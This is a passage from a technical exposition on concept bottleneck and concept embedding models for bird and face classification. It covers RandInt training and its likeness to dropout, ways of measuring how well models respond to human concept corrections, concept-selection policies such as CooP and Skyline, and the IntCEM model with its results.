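Suppose the tern photograph is in the training set. The tern's wings are black ($c = 1$), but the encoder gives "black wing" a probability of only 0.1. Without RandInt, the mixture is $0.1\hat{c}^+ + 0.9\hat{c}^-$, and the gradient of the task loss is split between the two vectors in the same proportions. The "absent" vector $\hat{c}^-$ therefore gets most of the training signal for identifying a bird with black wings.

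When RandInt corrects the concept, the mixture is $\hat{c}^+$ alone. The task gradient then reaches $\hat{c}^+$ with weight 1 and $\hat{c}^-$ with weight 0, while the concept loss continues to train both. With $p_\text{int} = 0.25$, the average weight on $\hat{c}^+$ is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.325,$$

more than three times its value without RandInt. The average weight on $\hat{c}^-$ falls from 0.9 to 0.675. (These are the direct weights. On uncorrected steps, the task loss can also change both vectors through $\hat{p}$, and a correction closes that route as well.)

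This suggests why a CEM without RandInt would respond poorly to corrections. A user corrects a concept when the encoder gets it wrong, and the correction substitutes a vector that has had little training on photographs like that one.

If the encoder assigns probability $q$ to a concept's true state, RandInt raises the average weight on the matching vector from $q$ to $q + p_\text{int}(1-q)$. With $p_\text{int} = 0.25$ and $q = 0.99$, the gain is only 0.0025. RandInt therefore mainly affects concepts the encoder gets wrong during training. If the encoder fits the training concepts almost perfectly, little of this effect remains, even if it makes many mistakes on new photographs.

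### RandInt as a form of dropout

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt to dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) switched off random units at each training step so that no unit could rely on particular others. Each random selection leaves a different, smaller network, and training finds shared weights that work across all of them.

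RandInt likewise trains a family of models with shared weights, one for each possible set of corrected concepts. With 112 concepts, there are $2^{112}$ such sets. In each model, some concept vectors learn from both the concept labels and the task, and others from the concept labels only.

The paper takes the analogy no further and gives no formula for the penalty. For a scalar CBM with a linear label predictor and squared loss, though, a short derivation (not from the paper) gives it exactly. Write $p$ for $p_\text{int}$ and let $m_i$ be 1 if RandInt corrects concept $i$ and 0 otherwise. The label predictor receives

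$$z_i = \hat{p}_i + m_i(c_i - \hat{p}_i)$$

and predicts $\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$. The average of $z_i$ over random masks is $\bar{z}_i = \hat{p}_i + p(c_i - \hat{p}_i)$, and its variance is $p(1-p)(c_i - \hat{p}_i)^2$. The masks are independent, so the variances add up, and the expected loss is the squared error at the average input plus the variance of the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{y})^2\big] = \Big(y - b - \sum_i w_i \bar{z}_i\Big)^2 + p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2 (c_i - \hat{p}_i)^2.$$

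The squared error on the right is the ordinary loss with each concept moved a fraction $p$ of the way towards its true value. At $p = 0.25$, this error uses 0.325 instead of 0.1 for the tern's "black wing". This encourages the label predictor to use the information the true concepts carry about the label.

The added sum penalizes the weights, most heavily for concepts the encoder predicts badly. For "black wing" on the tern photograph, where the error is 0.9, the penalty is $0.1875 \times 0.9^2 \times w^2$, or about $0.15w^2$. For a concept with an error of 0.05, it is only about $0.0005w^2$.

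Correcting concept $i$ alone changes the prediction by $w_i(c_i - \hat{p}_i)$, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of these changes, multiplied by $p(1-p)$. So in this simple model, RandInt penalises large responses to single corrections. It makes the model more responsive overall only if the benefit of using more accurate concepts outweighs the penalty. In joint training, the encoder can also reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts better, so the penalty acts as an extra concept loss, strongest for the concepts the label predictor uses most.

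The formula closely parallels one in *Dropout*. Srivastava and colleagues showed that, for linear regression, dropout is equivalent on average to a form of ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) states the same equivalence. Dropout's penalty on a weight depends on the size of the input, whereas RandInt's depends on the input's error. If a concept's true value is 0, correcting it is the same as dropping it, so the two penalties match.

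Dropout and RandInt differ more after training. With dropout, the developer rescales the weights so that the average input to each layer matches the average in training. RandInt has no equivalent, because moving every concept a quarter of the way towards its true value would require knowing that value. The label predictor therefore trains on somewhat better concepts than the encoder alone will give it, which may make it somewhat less accurate when no concepts are corrected.

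The penalty vanishes at $p = 0$, which is ordinary joint training, and at $p = 1$. For a scalar CBM, $p = 1$ is independent training, because the label predictor receives only true concepts and the task loss never reaches the encoder. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues likewise predict that, with a complete concept set, a scalar CBM will behave more like an independently trained one as $p_\text{int}$ approaches 1.

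In a CEM at $p_\text{int} = 1$, the task loss still trains the encoder through whichever vector the true value selects. But the label predictor never receives a mixture of the two vectors during training. Most photographs will produce mixtures once the model is in use.

### Which corrections the model meets in training

RandInt corrects each concept independently with probability $p_\text{int}$, so the number of corrections per training example follows a binomial distribution. With $p_\text{int} = 0.25$, this distribution differs greatly between the two image datasets.

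| | CUB, 112 concepts | CelebA, 6 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number corrected | 28 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Chance that none are corrected | about $10^{-14}$ | 18% |
| Chance that all are corrected | below $10^{-67}$ | 1 in 4,096 |

On CelebA, training covers every combination of corrected concepts many times. On CUB, most training examples have close to 28 corrected concepts, and only about one in 74,000 has ten or fewer. A birder who corrects two or three concepts, or none, is therefore using the model under conditions that almost never occur in training.

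Concept groups widen the gap between training and test corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, tested corrections on whole CUB groups, which average four concepts. If RandInt draws each concept independently, as the paper defines it, it corrects all of a four-concept group once in 256 examples on average. It leaves the group alone 32% of the time and corrects part of it the other 68%. "Black wing" might then be 1 while "grey wing" is still 0.8, a combination that no answer from the birder could produce.

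A linear label predictor may still work in this case, because each correction changes a species' score by an amount that does not depend on the other concepts. But training fits those amounts to give correct predictions when about 28 true values are present, and it does not directly check predictions made after only one or two corrections.

A developer can choose a different distribution. For their stochastic CBMs, Hoffmann and colleagues give a training procedure that picks exactly $L$ concepts at random, corrects them and predicts the label, then repeats this $N$ times for each photograph and averages the losses. With $L = 2$, every step would train the model on two corrections. The procedure still picks concepts uniformly. *Learning to Receive Help* criticises RandInt for this, among other things, and tries to improve on it with a learned policy.

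### Results on birds and faces

The 2022 experiments compared CEMs with three jointly trained CBMs: a Boolean one, which rounds each concept to 0 or 1; a scalar one, which passes on probabilities; and a hybrid, whose bottleneck has as many numbers as the CEM's. All had a linear label predictor, and the image models used the same ResNet-34 backbone. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds. Before any correction, mean task accuracy was as follows.

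| Model | CUB | CelebA | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 73.4% | 26.8% | 99.3% |
| Boolean CBM | 67.1% | 24.2% | 51.3% |
| Scalar CBM | 73.0% | 25.1% | 51.4% |
| Hybrid CBM | 70.7% | 30.2% | 99.2% |
| CEM with RandInt | 77.1% | 30.6% | 99.2% |

In XOR, an artificial task with two concepts, the label is "yes" if exactly one concept is true. The concepts determine the label completely, but no weighted sum of two scalars can compute it, so the scalar models do little better than guessing. A CEM's extra capacity can therefore help even when no concept is missing.

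On CelebA, the CEM and the hybrid have overlapping confidence intervals, so the results don't show that the CEM is more accurate there. The paper's text gives the CEM's lead over the ordinary network as 5%, but its table gives 3.8 percentage points. All the models that predict concepts had similar concept accuracy, so this can't explain differences in how they respond to corrections.

The researchers also introduced a concept alignment score. They group photographs by the model's stored representation of a concept, and the score measures how consistently the photographs in each group share the concept's true value. The CEM scored highest on both image datasets, with 86.1 on CUB and 79.5 on CelebA. But on CUB the ordinary network, trained without concept labels, scored 82.1, above the scalar CBM's 80.8. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because many bird concepts occur only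 in certain species, so a network that groups photographs by species will also group them by concept. A high score on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concepts themselves.

In the correction experiments, the researchers corrected randomly chosen concepts, or whole groups of concepts on CUB, and used the same choices for models with the same seed. They published the results only as curves, so the paper shows whether RandInt helped and roughly how much, but gives no exact figure.

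The curves show that CEMs trained with RandInt responded much better to corrections than those trained without it. On CelebA, they also overtook scalar CBMs once the researchers had corrected a large share of the concepts. After a user corrects all six concepts, a scalar CBM has no information left for choosing between the four remaining classes, but a CEM can still use the information in its vectors about the two unlabelled attributes.

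On CUB, where the concepts are complete, scalar CBMs trained jointly or independently tended to respond better to true corrections than CEMs did, but sequentially trained ones did not. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model had not improved at all with corrections, but it used logits, whereas the scalar CBMs here use probabilities. The case for combining embeddings with RandInt is therefore strongest when the concept set is incomplete.

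Replacing the backbone with the smaller ResNet-18 lowered accuracy but did not change the ranking of the models. Embedding size had little effect on corrections once each embedding had a moderate number of dimensions.

To choose $p_\text{int}$, the researchers trained CEMs on CUB with a range of values and compared them on validation data. Higher values slightly reduced accuracy before correction but increased it by much more after correction, with the improvement levelling off around 0.25. The paper reports these results, too, only as plots. The researchers say that 0.25 worked well on all their datasets, but they compared values systematically only on CUB. A value of 0.25 means 28 corrections per example on CUB but only one or two on CelebA.

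Later work has mostly kept the value anyway. *Learning to Receive Help* used 0.25 on every dataset, for both its new model and the CEMs it compared with. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) used the same value to train both kinds of model on breast ultrasound images. When such studies compare a CEM with its successor, both models have been trained with RandInt, so the comparison measures what the newer training adds to random corrections but not the effect of random corrections themselves.

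### Deliberately wrong corrections

Human experts make mistakes, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also set concepts to the wrong values on purpose. Boolean and scalar CBMs lost accuracy quickly. The CEM lost little accuracy when a few values were wrong, but more as their number grew. The hybrid's accuracy hardly changed, as had been the case with true corrections.

The researchers measure trust by accuracy after correction, and they present the CEM's tolerance as a reason for users to trust it. They suggest that the CEM may be tolerant because the "incorrect" vector still carries information about the task. If someone wrongly marks the tern's wings as not black, the model switches to $\hat{c}^-$, but it computed that vector from a photograph of a tern, so the vector may still indicate "tern".

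The same property could make a model ignore a true correction. With a linear label predictor, changing a concept's value from $\hat{p}_i$ to $v$ changes the score of a species by

$$(v - \hat{p}_i)\; w_i \cdot (\hat{c}_i^+ - \hat{c}_i^-),$$

where $w_i$ holds that species' weights on concept $i$. The formula is the same whether $v$ is right or wrong. If the two vectors for "black wing" have nearly the same effect on the scores for a given photograph, neither a mistake nor a valid correction will do much there.

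In a scalar CBM the difference between the vectors is always 1, so the model is equally sensitive to "black wing" on every photograph. A CEM's sensitivity can vary between photographs. Ideally the two vectors would be far apart when the encoder is wrong about the wing, so that a true correction has a large effect, and close together when it is right, so that a user's mistake has little effect. RandInt may encourage this by training the correct vector on photographs the encoder got wrong. The curves don't show whether it does, because they average over all photographs.

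### RandInt in other concept bottleneck models

RandInt does not require embeddings, so the researchers also trained their other models with $p_\text{int} = 0.25$. The main text reports only that these models did not show the benefit seen in CEMs. In the appendix, RandInt made standard CBMs slightly better on CUB but seemed to make them worse on CelebA. These results are also given only as plots.

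The researchers had predicted this split. They expected RandInt to help when the concepts were complete, by moving a scalar CBM towards independent training. With incomplete concepts, they expected it to act more like dropout and make the label predictor depend less on any one concept, so correcting a concept would have less effect.

The derivation for the linear model is consistent with both halves. If the true concepts determine the label, the label predictor benefits a lot from giving them large weights, and this benefit can exceed the penalty. If they leave much of the label unexplained, the benefit is smaller and the penalty is the same. Joint training on CelebA also rewards an encoder that stores information about the two missing attributes in its concept values, and every random correction removes some of that information.

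When RandInt corrects a concept in a scalar CBM, the label predictor receives a constant, so the task loss cannot improve the encoder's representation of that concept. In a CEM, the label predictor receives $\hat{c}^+$ or $\hat{c}^-$, so the task loss can still train the layers that produce the chosen vector. The researchers give this as the reason RandInt suits CEMs.

The results for Hybrid CBMs are harder to explain. Even after training with RandInt, they remained far behind CEMs in their response to corrections, although RandInt ought to help with at least one of their problems. In the earlier tern model, the ordinary loss did not determine how to divide the weight between the wing colour $c$ and its side-channel copy $z$. Whenever RandInt replaces a wrong $c$ with the true value, $c$ becomes a better predictor of the label than $z$, so weight should shift from $z$ to $c$. This holds for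 any $p_\text{int}$ above zero, although the effect is weak if the encoder makes few mistakes in training.

However, the hybrid's side channel had far more capacity than a single copied value. With 15 unlabelled units per concept, it may fit the training labels well enough that true concept values add nothing. But Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 model with 500 unlabelled units did respond well to corrections, after training with a loss that corrects *every* concept. RandInt with $p_\text{int} = 0.25$ leaves about three quarters of the concepts uncorrected, so the side channel stays useful in nearly every example. That could explain the difference, although the two experiments also used different concept sets and the 2022 paper did not try higher values of $p_\text{int}$ on hybrids.

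RandInt's benefit also depends on the rest of the training loss. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* tested it on MixCEM, a successor to the CEM, again with a probability of 0.25. On test images similar to the training data, RandInt generally made corrections more effective, but by much less than in the original CEMs. The paper attributes the smaller gain to another term in MixCEM's loss, which already trains the model to respond to corrections.

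## How responsiveness to corrections is measured

The evidence for RandInt consists almost entirely of intervention curves. From 2023 on, researchers showed how much these curves depend on choices that don't appear in the plot, such as which concepts the experimenter corrects first and where the "true" values come from. Even when those choices are the same for every model, people can disagree about which curve is better.

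### One pair of curves, several rankings

The table shows the accuracy of two invented bird models, each with four concept groups, as a user corrects one group after another. The last column shows their accuracy after the user sets all four groups to wrong values.

| Groups corrected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 82% | 83% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| Model B | 70% | 71% | 77% | 89% | 97% | 22% |

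The usual ways of summarising these curves disagree about which model is better.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 80% | 70% | A |
| Gain from the first correction | 2 points | 1 point | A |
| Gain from all four corrections | 4 points | 27 points | B |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 97% | B |
| Corrections needed to halve the error | never halves | 3 | B |
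| Average accuracy over 0 to 4 corrections | 82.6% | 80.8% | A |
| Average accuracy over 1 to 4 corrections | 83.25% | 83.5% | B |

A birder with time for one or two questions should use model A, and someone who will check every concept should use model B.

The two averages differ only in whether they include the uncorrected model, but this reverses the ranking. Researchers use both kinds. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* estimates the area under the whole accuracy curve, which gives a model credit for its accuracy before any corrections. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a CBM for tracking brain tumours on 3D scans, averages over one to eight corrections and leaves out the uncorrected model.

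An average can also hide a dip. When the *TRACE* researchers corrected the most useful concepts first, performance rose steeply over about five corrections. When they corrected the same model's concepts at random, performance fell below its starting level after more than two. Some of its concepts are tumour measurements and others are percentage changes derived from them, so correcting only some of them can leave the model with values that contradict each other. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports similar mid-sequence dips in jointly trained bird models. (A later section covers this partial harm.)

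The effect of wrong corrections is harder to interpret, because a small loss from them is a good sign only if the model also gains a lot from right ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues counted a CEM's tolerance of wrong corrections in its favour. But model A loses only 4 points to four wrong values and gains only 4 points from four right ones, so it may make little use of its concepts.

### Choosing which concept to correct

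Shin and colleagues compared six rules for choosing the next concept.

| Rule | Concept to correct next | Passes through the label predictor, for $k$ concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any | 1 |
| Uncertainty | the one with predicted probability closest to 0.5 | 1 |
| Concept loss | the one whose prediction is furthest from the truth | 1 |
| Contribution | the one with the largest value times gradient, summed over labels | 3 |
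| Expected change | the one whose answer should change the label probabilities most | $2k+2$ |
| Expected certainty | the one whose answer should make the label most certain | $2k+2$ |

The expected-change rule, for example, gives concept $i$ the score

$$s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,D(\hat{y}_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\,D(\hat{y}_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat{y}),$$

where $\hat{y}_{i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{i=1}$ are the label probabilities after setting the concept to 0 or 1, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

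On the bird data, halving the task error took 43 corrections chosen at random but 12 chosen by the uncertainty rule. On the SkinCon skin images, the expected-change rule did best among the practical rules, though its lead over random selection was smaller.

The concept-loss rule did exceptionally well on every dataset, but nobody can use it in practice because it requires the true concept values. Without those values, a rule can pass over a confident mistake. In the tern photograph, the encoder gives "black wing" a probability of 0.1, which is fairly confident but wrong. If "hooked beak" has a probability of 0.45, the uncertainty rule selects the beak first, while the concept-loss rule selects the wing.

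Computing the expected-change rule takes much less time than having a person label a concept. Shin and colleagues measured about 0.7 seconds for a person to label one bird concept and 0.03 milliseconds for one pass through the label predictor. With 112 concepts, the rule needs 226 passes, or about 7 milliseconds.

The unit of correction matters more. When users corrected whole groups, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups when they were chosen at random and 7 when they were chosen by the uncertainty rule. Those 7 groups contain about 28 concepts, at four per group, which is more than twice the 12 needed when the rule picks concepts individually. But a birder can settle a whole group by answering "what colour is the wing?", and seven such questions may be less work than twelve separate ones. Results also improved when a batch of photographs shared one budget, since more of the corrections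 could go to difficult photographs.

A rule that works for one model can fail for another. The expected-certainty rule did worse than random selection on bird models trained sequentially or jointly, and on synthetic data whose classes had unrelated concept profiles. But it was the best practical rule when the synthetic classes came in groups of ten with similar profiles. *SL-CBM* (2026) applied several of Shin and colleagues' rules to three bird models and found that corrections helped only the model it proposed and made the other two worse.

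### How the model and the labels shape the curve

Shin and colleagues also compared three ways of passing concepts to the label predictor. It received either the predicted probabilities, the same probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, or five random sets of 0s and 1s drawn from those probabilities, and in the last case the model averaged the five label predictions. Rounding and sampling could raise the error before any corrections, but the gap shrank as corrections accumulated, and it shrank faster with the uncertainty rule than with random selection. The gap should shrink because the three versions differ only in how they treat uncorrected concepts, so the label predictor receives the same values in all three once a user has corrected every concept.

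Corrections generally worked best after independent training, and on SkinCon they raised the error of joint and sequential models. The SkinCon task was to tell benign from malignant lesions using 22 concepts. Because 87% of the images belonged to one class, the researchers averaged the error over the two classes. The joint model's error was already low before any correction, and corrections still did not help after the researchers retrained it with concept-loss weights from 0.01 to 5. They suspect that 22 concepts are too few for the task and that the uncorrected models had relied on leaked information.

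The good results on birds depend partly on how researchers prepared the labels. Without majority voting within each species, random and uncertainty-based corrections did not reduce the error, and even the concept-loss rule began to increase it after about ten corrections.

Voting also makes some "true" values wrong for individual birds. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model tended to recognise these few only if their underparts concept was set to black. A birder who correctly reports white underparts could therefore make the prediction worse, while the simulated expert improves it by supplying the wrong colour.

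### CooP and the Skyline oracle

Koh and colleagues had corrected the X-ray concepts in one fixed order for every patient. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a policy called CooP that chooses a new question for each image after every answer. It scores each remaining concept $i$ by

$$\alpha \cdot \text{uncertainty}_i + \beta \cdot \text{importance}_i - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}_i,$$

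and asks about the concept with the highest score. Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction. Importance is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted label. The cost can reflect who has to answer: for chest X-rays, the researchers charged 1 for the easiest concepts to label, 3 for harder ones and 10 for the hardest. They tuned the three weights on validation data and left the CBM itself unchanged.

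The importance formula averages the label probability over the possible answers *before* comparing it with the current one, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose "black tern" has a probability of 0.5 and "black wing" is equally likely to be true or false. If "yes" would raise the tern's probability to 0.9 and "no" would lower it to 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the importance is zero, even though the answer would nearly settle whether the bird is a black tern. Shin and colleagues' expected-change rule avoids this because a divergence is never negative.

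CooP beat both random selection and the best fixed order on bird, knee X-ray and chest X-ray data. The paper's abstract reports a 5–10% gain over competitive baselines from five questions, while its results section reports a 20–25% gain over any fixed order. On the bird data, choosing questions by uncertainty alone or importance alone also beat the fixed order, and combining the two worked better still.

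Chauhan and colleagues built an oracle called Skyline to estimate how much better a policy could do. For each test image, it tries setting each remaining concept to its true value and picks the one that most improves the prediction of the true label. Skyline clearly outperformed CooP on all three datasets. But it uses the label the model is supposed to predict, so part of its lead may be unattainable for any real policy.

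Skyline is also only an approximate upper bound. It searches one step ahead, so it can miss two concepts that are useless separately but decisive together. It continues until it has corrected every concept, and Chauhan and colleagues noticed that accuracy sometimes fell along the way. They attribute this to the one-step search and to concepts that were rare in the training data. The published results are for independently trained models, so these drops are not limited to joint training.

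One of their example photographs raises a doubt about all such simulations. CooP asked about the colour under a bird's tail, which was in shadow, and about the shape of its folded wings. These are sensible questions for a simulated expert who can look up the species' labels. A person looking at the same photograph might not be able to answer either one. (Errors by real users come up in a later section.)

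### Intervenability

A curve doesn't give a developer a single quantity to optimise. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, defined one and called it intervenability. It is the expected fall in task loss after correction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim\pi}\Big[L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}),y\big) - L_Y\big(f(c'),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $c'$ is the list of concept values after the user edits it, and $\pi$ describes which edits the user makes. Positive intervenability means that the edits help on average. If the user always corrects the same set of concepts $S$, intervenability equals $-\eta(S)$, the harm defined earlier with its sign reversed.

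The result depends heavily on $\pi$. When the loss counts wrong labels, correcting one group gives model A an intervenability of 0.02 and model B 0.01, while correcting all four gives A 0.04 and B 0.27. Laguna and colleagues add that a low value does not always mean the model is flawed. If the encoder already predicts the concepts almost perfectly, there is little left to correct, and if the concepts carry no information about the label, a good model's predictions should not depend on them.

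The same researchers wanted to correct ordinary neural networks that have no concept layer. Their method needs a small set of examples with concept labels and works in three steps:

1. They train a probe $q$, a small model that predicts the concepts from the network's activations $z$ at some intermediate layer.
2. When a user supplies concept values $c'$, they search for new activations $z'$ that minimise $\lambda L_C(q(z'), c') + d(z, z')$. The first term makes the probe's predictions agree with the user, and the second, usually Euclidean distance, keeps the new activations close to the old ones.
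3. They run the rest of the network on $z'$ to get a new label.

If the network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter, for instance, a user can correct a few concepts such as "fierce" and "timid", and the edited activations may then produce the right label. This works only if the activations contain the concepts and the probe reads them accurately; otherwise the edit can do harm.

To make the network more responsive, Laguna and colleagues then fine-tuned the layers above the edited one to predict the label from $z'$. They froze the layers below, so the probe stayed valid. Like RandInt, this method trains the label-predicting part on corrected concepts, but the loss is computed only on predictions made after an edit. A more general version mixes in the ordinary loss with weight $1-\beta$, but the experiments used $\beta = 1$.

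Fine-tuning cost little or no accuracy before correction, measured here by AUC, and made corrections more effective on every dataset.

| Data | AUC before correction: original network | AUC before correction: fine-tuned | Corrections to the original | Corrections to the fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete concepts | 0.686 | 0.695 | helped | helped about as much as in a CBM |
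| Animal photographs (AwA2) | 0.996 | 0.996 | helped | results better than a CBM's |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.879 | 0.873 | helped | helped more |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.789 | 0.808 | did not help | results better than a CBM's |

In the synthetic data with complete concepts, fine-tuning had a clear effect with as little as 0.5% of the original validation set (about 50 labelled examples). An incomplete version had 30 labelled concepts and 90 hidden ones. Ordinary networks outperformed the CBM on this version, and still did after fine-tuning made them more responsive to corrections. Corrections made a CBM built on top of the frozen network perform worse. Training the network to predict concepts as an extra task worked less well than fine-tuning on corrections, which fits the earlier diagnosis that a model learns to use corrections when the loss includes them.

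The comparison with CBMs is weaker than it looks because those CBMs were jointly trained, which often makes models respond poorly to corrections. The researchers report that the training method made little difference on their synthetic data, but this may not hold for X-rays.

The chest X-ray task is also unusual in that a single concept can determine the label. The label is whether the radiologist's report contains any finding, and the 13 concepts include fracture and pneumonia, so a confirmed fracture is enough. The large gains after fine-tuning are therefore less impressive, and it is more surprising that the original network failed to respond.

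### Concept integrity and the effect of wrong values

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* examines whether a model's internal organisation can predict how it responds to corrections. The paper sorts the filters in one layer of an image network, each of which responds to some visual pattern, into 16 groups by how similarly they respond. It then computes two scores. Group coherence (GC) is high when the filters in each group mostly track the same concept. Concept coverage (CC) is high when most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. The concept integrity score is $\sqrt{GC \cdot CC}$, so it is high only when both scores are high.

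The researchers also trained a CBM with a penalty that encourages well-separated groups. On the bird data, the models compared as follows.

| Model | Group coherence | Concept coverage | Integrity score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 65.3% |
| CEM | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 | 68.8% |
| CBM with the grouping penalty | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 | 68.7% |

They then replaced predicted concepts with true values and, separately, with false ones. The CBM with the grouping penalty gained more than the CEM from true values and lost more from false ones, and the pattern was similar on animals and faces. They conclude that higher integrity goes with greater responsiveness to both true and false values.

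The ordinary CBM fits this conclusion less well. It had a lower integrity score than the penalised model on all three datasets, yet it gained more from true values, though the penalised model came close. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the paper describes the link between integrity score and gain as an association, not a cause.

The paper warns against treating responsiveness as a direct measure of leakage. A strong response shows that the label predictor uses the values a user can change, but not what else those values contain. In Havasi and colleagues' cat-and-dog example, correcting "fur" changes the label because the concept value contained leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model responded well to corrections even though it had 500 unlabelled units.

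### What a sound evaluation should report

An evaluation should give accuracy before any correction, after the few corrections a user might realistically make, and after all of them. It should compare the effects of right and wrong values and repeat the experiment over several training runs. It should also count the correct predictions that corrections make wrong. If a correction fixes the predictions for 12 photographs in a hundred and makes 7 others wrong, the accuracy curve shows only a 5-point rise.

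Papers that report the curve should also state the rule for choosing concepts, whether each step corrects one concept or a group, what value represents certainty, and how the researchers produced the "true" labels. Comparisons should use the same rules and budget for every model. Random selection is a useful baseline, but papers should also report results for at least one practical rule, and should present results from oracles such as Skyline separately.

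A model can also respond well to corrections and still not be worth using. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a CBM's accuracy after correction with that of an ordinary network that needs no human help. If such a network reached 85% on the invented bird task, model A would never reach that accuracy, and model B would reach it only after three corrections.

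They also question the use of CUB, the dataset in 72 of the 123 papers they surveyed. They say its concept labels are noisy, missing and subjective, and that correcting them has no clear practical purpose. They instead generate pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts through a known rule. A researcher can then hide a concept or add labelling errors and see which change makes corrections fail.

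To measure the work saved by automation, Skirzyński and colleagues take the share of cases a model handles at a required level of accuracy and subtract the average share of concepts that a person checks per case. Suppose corrections raise the share of cases handled from 20% to 40%, but people have to check a quarter of the concepts on average. The work saved falls from 20% to 15%, even though the model responds to corrections as intended.

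## Learned correction sequences and corrections that spread

CooP and the other selection rules choose the next concept for a model that is already trained. *Learning to Receive Help* trains the rule and the model together. Its intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) is a CEM with an extra network $\psi$, called the policy, that selects the next concept to ask about.

The paper criticizes RandInt for penalizing a wrong label equally whether the model has received two true concept values or fifty, so nothing in training pushes the model to do better when it gets more help. It also criticizes RandInt for correcting every concept equally often, whereas a user who follows a sensible rule will correct some concepts much more than others.

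### An IntCEM training step

For the tern photograph, a training step on CUB runs as follows:

1. A random mask corrects each of the 28 concept groups with probability 0.25, which makes about seven groups on average. This is RandInt applied to whole groups.
2. The training program draws a number $T$ of further corrections, uniformly between 1 and a maximum that rises from 2 to 6 as training proceeds.
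3. The policy $\psi$ receives the current concept vectors and the mask, and returns a probability for each group. The program samples one group from these probabilities, say wing colour, and writes in its true values. It does this $T$ times, and $\psi$ receives the updated vectors each time.
4. At each of these $T$ steps, the program also works out which group the Skyline oracle would have corrected.
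5. The label predictor predicts the species twice, once after the initial mask and once after the $T$ further corrections.

Training then updates all the weights to reduce

$$L = L_\text{pred} + \lambda_\text{roll} L_\text{roll} + \lambda_\text{concept} L_\text{concept}.$$

$L_\text{concept}$ is the usual concept loss. $L_\text{roll}$ trains the policy to imitate Skyline. If $s_t$ is the group Skyline would correct at step $t$, and $\psi_t(s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that group, then

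$$L_\text{roll} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \psi_t(s_t).$$

Skyline needs the true label, which is available in training but not to a user, so $\psi$ has to predict Skyline's choices from the concept vectors and the mask.

The prediction loss combines the two label predictions. Write $\ell_0$ for the cross-entropy of the label after the initial mask and $\ell_T$ for the cross-entropy after the further corrections. Then

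$$L_\text{pred} = \frac{\ell_0 + \gamma^T \ell_T}{1 + \gamma^T}.$$

With the paper's usual value of $\gamma = 1.1$ and $T = 6$, $\gamma^T$ is about 1.77, so the loss weights the earlier prediction by 0.36 and the later one by 0.64. With $T = 1$, the weights are 0.48 and 0.52. The loss therefore penalizes an error more when it follows a longer sequence of corrections.

Sampling a group would normally block the gradient, so the researchers use Gumbel-Softmax, which treats the discrete choice as smooth when computing gradients. The prediction loss can then also train the policy to select groups that lead to a better final label.

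The "earlier" prediction already includes corrections to the groups in the initial mask. On CUB, the mask leaves all 28 groups uncorrected only about once in 3,000 examples, so IntCEM, like RandInt, almost never trains on a bird photograph without corrections.

### Results on digits, birds and faces

The researchers tested IntCEM on five tasks. In the first, each input is twelve handwritten digits, and the label is whether their sum reaches 30, half the maximum possible. The second is the same task with concept labels for only eight of the twelve digits. The others are CUB, CUB with a quarter of its concept groups, and the CelebA task with six of eight attributes labelled. The baselines were a CEM trained with RandInt and CBMs trained jointly, sequentially and independently. All used the same architecture where possible and five random seeds.

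The table compares the CEM with the IntCEM selected on validation data. The digit results are AUC and the rest are accuracy. Corrections came in random order.

| Task | No corrections: CEM | No corrections: IntCEM | A quarter corrected: CEM | A quarter corrected: IntCEM | All corrected: CEM | All corrected: IntCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.1 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 99.5 |
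| Digits, incomplete | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 95.0 |
| CUB | 79.0 | 78.0 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 96.8 | 99.9 |
| CUB, incomplete | 75.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| CelebA | 31.0 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 48.1 | 70.0 |

On the digit tasks, IntCEM has most of its lead before any corrections are made. The bird results are better evidence of responsiveness to corrections, because IntCEM starts about a point behind and finishes three to five points ahead. On CelebA, it starts higher and gains far more. IntCEM also beats all the CBMs on every task after corrections.

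### Better questions and better use of the answers

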